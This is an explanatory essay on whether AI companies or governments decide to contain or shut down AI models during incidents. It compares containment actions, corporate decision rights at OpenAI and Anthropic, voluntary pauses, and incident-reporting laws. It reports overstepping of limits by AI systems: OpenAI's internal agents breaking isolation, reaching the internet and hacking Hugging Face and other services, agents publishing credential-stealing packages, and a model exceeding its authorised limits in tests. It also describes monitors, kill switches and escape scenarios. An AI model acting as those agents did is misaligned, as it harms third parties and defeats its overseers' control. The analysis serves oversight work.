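# Who decides to stop an AI model in an incident: the company or the government

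## The decisions at stake and who can hold them

On 12 June 2026, the U.S. government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic switched the model off for every customer, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a company produces by training on text and other data and then runs on specialised chips in data centres. Customers use it through a website or app, or through a programming interface that lets them build it into their own products. Many models now also work as agents that write and run code, browse the web and operate other people's software with little supervision. When a model causes serious harm, or looks likely to, someone has to decide whether to limit it. The developer,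 which controls the machines, usually makes that decision at first. Governments have begun to claim part of it, and the US government is doing so with little law to rely on. The legal scholar Oren Perez notes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems.

### Containment actions, from mildest to most severe

A containment action is any step that limits a model during an incident. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives developers an early list of these actions, ranging from blocking particular users, through limiting how often and for what purposes people may use a model, to full shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026, has a newer list that adds switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the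 model. The table below merges the two lists. Its last row comes from *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for catastrophes in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control. The speeds in the table are estimates based on how each step works, not measurements.

| Action | What it does | Speed | Who bears the cost | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
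| Restrict users | Blocks certain accounts or groups, or admits only a vetted list | Minutes, if the developer can identify the group | Blocked users, innocent ones included | Yes |
| Throttle | Caps requests, outputs or computing power per hour | Minutes | Heavy users and businesses built on the model | Yes |
| Disable a capability | Filters outputs, or cuts off web access and other tools | Minutes for an existing switch, days or weeks for a new filter | People with a legitimate need for that capability | Yes |
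| Roll back | Sends requests to an earlier version | Minutes to hours, if that version is ready to run | Users whose software depends on the newer version | Yes |
| Suspend | Stops all answers for a time | Minutes to hours | Every user | Yes, though some customers may have left |
| Withdraw | Takes the model off the market with no set date of return | Minutes to hours | Every user, and the developer's revenue | Yes, while the weights survive |
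| Power off | Cuts electricity to the servers | Minutes, with access to the site | Also anyone else who uses those servers | Yes |
| Delete | Destroys the weights and related systems | Hours or longer, depending on the number of copies | The developer, and investigators who need evidence | No |
| Shut down shared infrastructure | Isolates networks, denies computing power or cuts electricity across a region | Uncertain | The general public | Only in part: the damage remains |

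The order is rough, since blocking every user in one country can do more damage than suspending the model for an hour. A narrow step also works only if the developer can target it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so a restriction on some users led it to withdraw the model for everyone. Narrow fixes can also be slow. Anthropic then took up to eighteen days to train a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported way around the model's safeguards. The new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

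Stopping a model also does harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the software that customers have built on a model, send those customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its model Galactica within three days, before much depended on either. Dependence grows over time, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to act once a model is built into many products. This is their main reason for wanting partial measures, which let companies act early on limited evidence with less harm.

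The AI Kill Switch Act would require a government order to be proportionate to the incident. In *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that officials use only the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, according to the UA.News article *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Under either proposal, the government could order that a model be throttled rather than shut down.

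Whether a stop can be reversed depends mostly on whether the model's weights are preserved. A company under an order issued through the AI Kill Switch Act would have to preserve them and the model's operating records, which would keep a restart possible and save the evidence. The measures at the far end of the table are harder to reverse because, Gruetzemacher argues, a hostile system may have left dormant copies on other machines, so lifting containment before someone has removed the threat would bring back the original danger. His scenarios are hypothetical, and he would accept enormous damage to end them, including a loss of power that could cut off life-support equipment.

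Pausing training falls outside this scale because a model in training has no customers yet. The developer halts the run and can normally resume it from a saved copy. The pause delays the work and leaves chips idle, and nearly all of that loss falls on the developer. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the California recommendations list halting training alongside disabling agents and restricting access.

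### Hosted, internal and open-weight models

How many of these actions are available depends on where the model runs. A developer can switch off a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls or rents, but may have to do so in several places. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through its own services and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and when the model returned, Anthropic had to restore access on those clouds separately. Agents complicate matters further because, as Perez points out, control over them is divided among many actors, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

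Some models run only inside the company that built them, for research or testing. Stopping one deprives the public of nothing, so the choices are simple: end the test, pause training, or cut the agents off from the internet. But outsiders may not know the model exists. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later. So only Hugging Face acted during the attack, and it had no power over the model.

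Legislation covers models used only by their developers unevenly. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that make a system available to third parties, so a model that never leaves its developer appears to fall outside it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

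The developer of an open-weight model has published its files, so anyone may have downloaded them and no one can recall every copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them. The developer can take down its own download page and ask cloud companies to refuse to run the model, but publishing the files was the decision that mattered. The remaining work is mostly to warn likely targets, repair the weaknesses that the model can exploit, and trace the people who misuse it.

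A hosted model can also become impossible to withdraw if it is stolen or leaked. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a case in which outsiders use a leaked model to defeat the safeguards of a second company's hosted model. The second company withdraws its own model because the leaked one can no longer be withdrawn. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) similarly states that shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward while they remain in data centres, but that tracking down systems that have escaped could prove "very difficult or effectively impossible". According to Al Bayan, the California recommendations also acknowledge this problem for models already running on independent outside servers.

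### Decision rights

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular choice. In an incident, several people are involved in that choice without having the authority to make it. An engineer informs the decision by reporting what the model did, and an outside expert advises by recommending a suspension. The holder of the decision right makes the choice and may reject the advice. Someone with a veto can block that choice but cannot replace it with another. The staff who change the settings on the servers carry out the decision, whether or not they agree with it.

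The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a law can divide these roles. The company reports the incident, the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence advise, and the Secretary of Homeland Security decides. The company then carries out the order and confirms that it has done so. Nobody holds a veto. The company may ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, and may go to court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order.

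Each right to decide covers a particular action. A developer may be free to suspend its model on its own judgment but need permission to restart it. Different parties may therefore be in charge of different decisions during a single incident.

### A ladder of transfer

In a handoff, the right to decide on a containment action moves, in whole or in part, from a developer to a government. Governments can be involved to five degrees, and only the last three amount to a handoff.

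1. The government is told. This is notice, and it moves no decision right. The summaries that developers send to California under SB 53 belong here.
2. The government is consulted. Officials give a view and the company still decides. OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request; Perez notes that the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements and that OpenAI complied under protest. On paper it could have refused.
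3. The government must consent. It now holds a veto, while the company keeps the right to propose. Anthropic restored Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a group of U.S. organisations only after the government had approved this on 26 June.
4. The government directs the company. A binding order replaces the developer's own decision, which makes it an override, though the company's staff still do the work. The order of 12 June was of this kind.
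5. The government takes over. Officials both decide and act, for instance by isolating a network or cutting the power to a data centre. Gruetzemacher's most severe measures require this, since no AI company controls a national grid.

Governments need not climb the rungs in order. A government can also have the power to direct without displacing the developer from the start. The California recommendations leave the first response to the company and, as Al Bayan describes them, bring in the state only when the danger is grave and the company cannot or will not act. The point at which such a condition is met is a handoff point, where the decision right passes from the company to the government.

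### Formal and real authority

The ladder describes formal rights. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It shows how one side can hold formal authority while a better-informed side holds real authority.

In their model a principal, such as a board of directors, holds the right to choose among projects, and an agent, such as a manager, investigates them. The principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because choosing blind could be worse. Her expected payoff is

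EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is her gain from her favourite project, α (between 0 and 1) measures how well the agent's favourite serves her, and g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term carries the argument: with probability (1 − E)e the agent gets his way, although he has no right to decide anything.

Suppose that the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model is a ministry and the agent is a developer, and that the ministry understands an incident with probability 0.2 and the developer with probability 0.9 (both numbers are invented). The ministry then decides on its own knowledge in 20 percent of cases and approves the developer's recommendation in 72 percent. In the remaining 8 percent neither side knows enough and no one acts, which in an incident would mean that the AI system keeps running. Aghion and Tirole also find that urgency and overload shift real authority towards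 the agent, and an official in a fast-moving incident is likely to face both.

Their account traces real authority to information. In an AI incident, it also comes from technical means. An official may order a stop that only the company's engineers can carry out, because they hold the credentials and know which servers run the model. The engineers can also say whether a narrower measure is feasible, and the official will find it hard to contradict them.

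Perez offers some evidence that the right to stop an AI system and the means to do so can be missing independently. He had two language models from different laboratories classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The exact shares deserve little weight, because judging what someone could have stopped takes a good deal of guesswork and the two language models may share the same blind spots. If the pattern holds, new legal powers alone would help least with agents, which are the systems lawmakers now worry about most.

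Some proposals cover the ability to shut a model down as well as the right to order it. The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Once a company confirmed that it had carried out an emergency order, officials would have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that California's advisers want developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason for its article *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. His objection is strongest when officials would have to learn of an attack, understand it and issue an order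 while it was still under way, and weaker when a model stays dangerous for weeks.

Formal authority can also reduce what its holder learns. Aghion and Tirole show that when a principal and an agent want different things, the agent may share less if the principal has the right to decide, because he fears what she will do once she is well informed. When their aims are close enough, her authority can instead encourage him to share more. A government that gains the power to order a stop may therefore hear less from the developers most likely to oppose it.

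## Who inside a company can stop a model

Until a government intervenes, someone at the developer has the right to decide on a containment action. OpenAI's published rules identify who decides on a launch, but they are much less clear about who decides once a model is in use.

OpenAI's rules come from two documents. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could contribute to severe harm through biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

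### Launching a model and withdrawing one

Before a launch, OpenAI tests the model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical capability threshold. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while a Critical model creates a new route. Both need sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

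The group then recommends launching the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The chief executive also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. He can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

Only OpenAI's board can overrule its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board's Safety and Security Committee may review his decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or impose a different one. The committee is also somewhat independent of him, as OpenAI announced in September 2024 that he no longer sat on it.

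These rules apply when OpenAI launches a model or changes one significantly, so a model that keeps running unchanged needs no new approval. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working, it promises to check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it does not specify who may suspend the model in the meantime. Under a fast-track process for dangers that develop quickly, the advisory group handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with the chief executive on any immediate response.

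The newer framework adds an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, under which response teams investigate incidents and, if necessary, act to contain them. OpenAI's published summary of the plan does not name anyone who may withdraw a model, though the full plan may. That person is most likely the chief executive, since he makes "all final decisions" under the older document. In Europe, a separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, is the legal provider of OpenAI's most powerful models, and its own board oversees their risks. It is unclear whether that board could withdraw a model there against the chief executive's wishes.

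| Decision at OpenAI | Who advises or raises the alarm | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a model, or change one significantly | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The board |
| Continue developing a model at the Critical threshold | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The board |
| Respond to a fast-developing danger | Safety Advisory Group, on a fast track | Its chair coordinates with the chief executive, who has the final say | The board |
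| Pause training or a test after a top-priority alert (since August 2026) | Automated monitoring | The safety, security and research teams on call | Not stated |
| Suspend or withdraw a model in public use | Incident response teams | Not stated, probably the chief executive | Probably the board |

The missing entry in the last row matters because a model in use keeps running until somebody stops it, whereas a new model stays off the market until somebody approves it. Uncertainty about who may stop a model in use therefore makes it more likely to stay on. Safety drills could reduce that uncertainty, but in the 2025 revision OpenAI gave them a lower priority and shifted its attention to continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but it is less likely to show whether the staff on duty know who can order a shutdown.

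### Letting staff on call stop research

For research, OpenAI moved part of the decision away from top leadership in August 2026. It described the change on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated detectors now monitor models during training and testing, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

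Under this rule, doubt leads to a stop, and nobody has to persuade the chief executive first. However, OpenAI did not explain what happens if the three teams disagree. The monitoring covers models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, during reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) and during tests in which they use tools. From 7 August it also covered every use of tools by Astra, a more powerful model that OpenAI had not yet released. The post contains no comparable rule for models already in public use.

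OpenAI gave more detail on 18 November. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company can now stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an instruction, and that the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Together, the August and November targets allow about an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause, with 35 seconds for the technical stop and the rest for detection and judgment.

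OpenAI's announcement *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. This wording makes it hard to tell which decisions reach either body.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

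Anthropic once tried to settle part of the question in advance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind from an AI company. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

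A pledge like this takes some discretion away from the people in charge. They still judge how capable a model is and whether its protections are adequate, but if they find the protections inadequate for its capabilities, they are supposed to pause whatever the consequences. Because the trigger was a level of capability, the pledge was better suited to a danger that a company could foresee than to a sudden incident.

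In a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic also committed to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for the policy. AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, took on the role after the policy's first year, and that Anthropic had admitted to completing some evaluations three days late. The 2025 text already left room for measures short of a pause. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could introduce immediately, the company promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

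Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but argued that the old policy had never bound the company as firmly as many believed. Anthropic could always revise it, and the text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

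Karnofsky is right that a company can rewrite its own promise, but doing so in public has drawbacks for the company. The old wording required Anthropic to do this before carrying on without adequate protections. Under the new wording, Anthropic can carry on within its policy, provided it judges that a rival is close behind. This is defensible, because if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But several developers in a close race could all reason this way, and then none of them would pause.

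Anthropic showed in June 2026 that it would rely on its own judgment about a model already on sale. It refused a government request to withdraw Fable 5, and the order of 12 June then overrode that refusal.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out how companies should supervise themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main passages. The accord has four layers:

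1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

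None of the four layers specifies who may suspend or withdraw a model. The internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company corrects problems, which could include taking a model offline, but the accord does not specify the remedy. The outside auditor can report that a control has failed but has no power to stop a model. The four layers also do not include telling the government about a failure.

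The accord is also cautiously worded. Its signatories "believe" that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that the controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". They say they are committed to carrying these out whether or not the law requires it, and accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the text sets out what companies should do and creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

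Enforcement is therefore up to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single testing method, although the companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards. A company can apparently choose its own auditor and decide what to do about a bad report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

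OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind. The accord's main contribution is to set a common minimum that also covers Google, Meta and xAI, whose leaders have now accepted that an independent committee of directors should receive reports on safety controls. The accord leaves each of these three companies to decide whether that committee, the chief executive or a safety officer can withdraw a model.

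### The pauses of 2026

The Hugging Face attack happened before most of OpenAI's new arrangements existed. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune (2026) did not name.

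OpenAI first stopped its frontier models, its most advanced ones, from running in its research clusters, but only where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company disclosed this pause on 18 August, four weeks after it had traced the attack to its own agents, but did not give its start and end dates. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold then. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement-learning run on 28 August, 39 days after it had identified its agents as the likely attackers.

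By then OpenAI had also slowed development of Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack, and postponed its release until the right safeguards were in place. The company had concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, as it announced the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, the first it had classified at that level. The release began two days later, as AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

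OpenAI followed its written rules closely when it delayed Astra. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and OpenAI acted within days of the test results. The rules were less useful after the July attack. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which a model used tools. It acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the document after concluding that Astra might already have reached it.

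A further pause, covering reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, began on 20 September after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the strengthened defences, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed work on 1 October, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, three weeks later, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

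Outsiders had only partly checked OpenAI's security. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters article of 28 September. On 18 November, the company still cited it as an example of a model it was holding back.

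| Event | When OpenAI knew | What it stopped | When work resumed | Known part played by government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | 20 July | Some internal use of models, then two weeks of reinforcement learning (disclosed 18 August) | In stages, with a large run on 28 August | No order reported |
| Possible Critical capabilities in Astra | 6 August | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Release began on 3 September | OpenAI informed the administration |
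| Research model reaches the internet | 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 1 October (disclosed 23 October) | No order reported |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised limits in tests | Not disclosed | The planned October release | Still held back on 18 November | No order reported |

It is unclear who at OpenAI made these decisions. The company's account of 18 August uses "we" throughout and names no officer or committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate would have made the decision to delay Astra on the advisory group's recommendation, but this is inferred from the rules. The government's part in Astra's case is better documented. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay. OpenAI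 notified the government but kept the right to decide.

Anthropic made a similar choice that summer, halting external cyber evaluations from 23 July.

### Commercial pressure and the record so far

The main reason not to rely on a company to stop its own model is that the people who decide are also responsible for its revenue. A pause costs the company money immediately, while the harm from continuing may fall on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, or may never occur. At OpenAI, the chief executive chooses the members of his own safety group, which can advise but not delay him. The board can delay him, but only if it learns of the problem and decides to intervene.

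Competition adds to the pressure. The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that its own change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. They make the clause stricter than Fortune (2025) suggested when it described OpenAI as willing to consider releasing a model with "critical risk" once a rival had released a similar one. Safety experts were divided over the revision of the framework that included this clause. Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, both companies have let their caution depend partly on what their competitors do.

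Accounts also conflict about the staff behind OpenAI's decisions. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. If the newspaper is right, the people who assess catastrophic risks lost their dedicated team when the company most needed them. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as disbanding a team, so the dispute is weak evidence either way.

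In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI paused training twice, delayed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and no government is known to have ordered any of it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI wrote that these decisions came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

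OpenAI's directors also have a legal reason to resist commercial pressure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. Under the one that the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers most important, directors deciding on safety and security may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. This strengthens the board's formal position, but the board normally acts after the chief executive has decided, and it may hear about an incident mainly from him.

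The voluntary pauses are evidence that companies sometimes stop without a government making them, but weaker evidence that a company would stop without any outside pressure. OpenAI acted after its agents had broken into another company's systems, while the press was watching and, from 23 July, the AI Kill Switch Act was before Congress. The pause also made commercial sense, since a second attack could have cost far more than two weeks of training.

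All of OpenAI's decisions concerned training, internal use or unreleased models, so none took a product away from paying customers. These pauses therefore did not test O'Brien and colleagues' concern that companies will hesitate to stop a model once many businesses depend on it. The nearest test in 2026 was Fable 5, which Anthropic kept on sale until the government ordered otherwise.

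## What a company must tell the government, and when

OpenAI told the White House that it was delaying Astra, though it could probably have kept quiet without breaking any federal rule. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), no US federal system generally requires developers to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require companies to tell people when certain kinds of personal data leak. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test, with no leak and no harm to investors or customers, may have no clear duty to disclose it.

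Requiring a company to notify the government is the mildest form of government involvement, and it leaves the decision to stop a model with the company. Notice still matters because officials cannot use their powers in an incident they have not heard about. New York's legislature gave a similar reason for its own law. The law's findings, published by the New York State Senate, describe reporting as a way to monitor models whose capabilities may threaten the public.

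In Aghion and Tirole's model, notifying the government raises the chance that whoever holds formal authority, the right to decide, understands the situation. Suppose a ministry already has that right, and reports raise its chance of understanding the situation from 20 to 50 percent, while the developer's stays at 90 percent (all invented numbers). The ministry would then decide on its own knowledge in half of all cases, and the share of cases in which neither side knows enough would fall from 8 to 5 percent.

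### The duties compared

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The table below uses the text of SB 53 from the legal research site Counsel Stack, the text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

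| Law | Trigger | Start of the clock | Deadline | Recipient | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary report | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Review the report and pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies |
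| SB 53, urgent report | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers that the incident poses this risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | Use whatever powers it already has |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Monitor developers and make rules under the Act |
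| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | No fixed starting point | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Use the report to enforce the Act, and share information with US regulators |

The European reporting duty comes closest to involving officials in the decision, because the company must also report possible corrective measures to the AI Office, though the company still decides what to do.

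SB 53 requires much less. An ordinary report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to say whether the model is still running or what the company has done to contain it, which an official considering a suspension would want to know. An urgent report may go to the police, who can act quickly but may know little about AI, and Cal OES may not get its own copy for up to 15 days.

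A third state law is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also requires developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities (LaRoche, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). An audit could expose an incident that a company had failed to report, but the Illinois auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is easy to do if the framework is vague.

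Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

### How the company starts the clock

California's 15-day reporting period begins only after the developer notices an event, traces it to its own model and classifies it as a critical safety incident. If the developer decides the event was less serious, the period doesn't begin.

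The definition leaves plenty of events outside. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Under the law, this means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property.
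- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents, but lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, the company would therefore not have to report it unless someone had been hurt. Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

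The deception category requires no injury, but it requires a judgment about catastrophic risk. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, by the AI law research group LawAI, argues that developers cannot make this judgment with confidence. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI points out that the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack may have been trained with less, and that smaller models will probably overtake today's largest ones as training becomes more efficient.

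The start of New York's reporting period is harder to delay. The period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if no committee has yet classified it. A regulator could later ask when the engineers had the facts. But this rule affects only the timing of reports, and a developer doesn't have to report an event that falls outside the definition of an incident.

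In Europe, it is unclear what counts as a "serious incident". The AI Act defines the term as an event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote this definition for finished AI systems before they added rules for the underlying models. LawAI notes that "property" appears to mean physical objects, which would leave out most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both include serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding.

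OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI suspects that the uncertain definition was part of the reason. It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that never reach the European market, so an attack by purely internal models might go unreported under a narrow reading.

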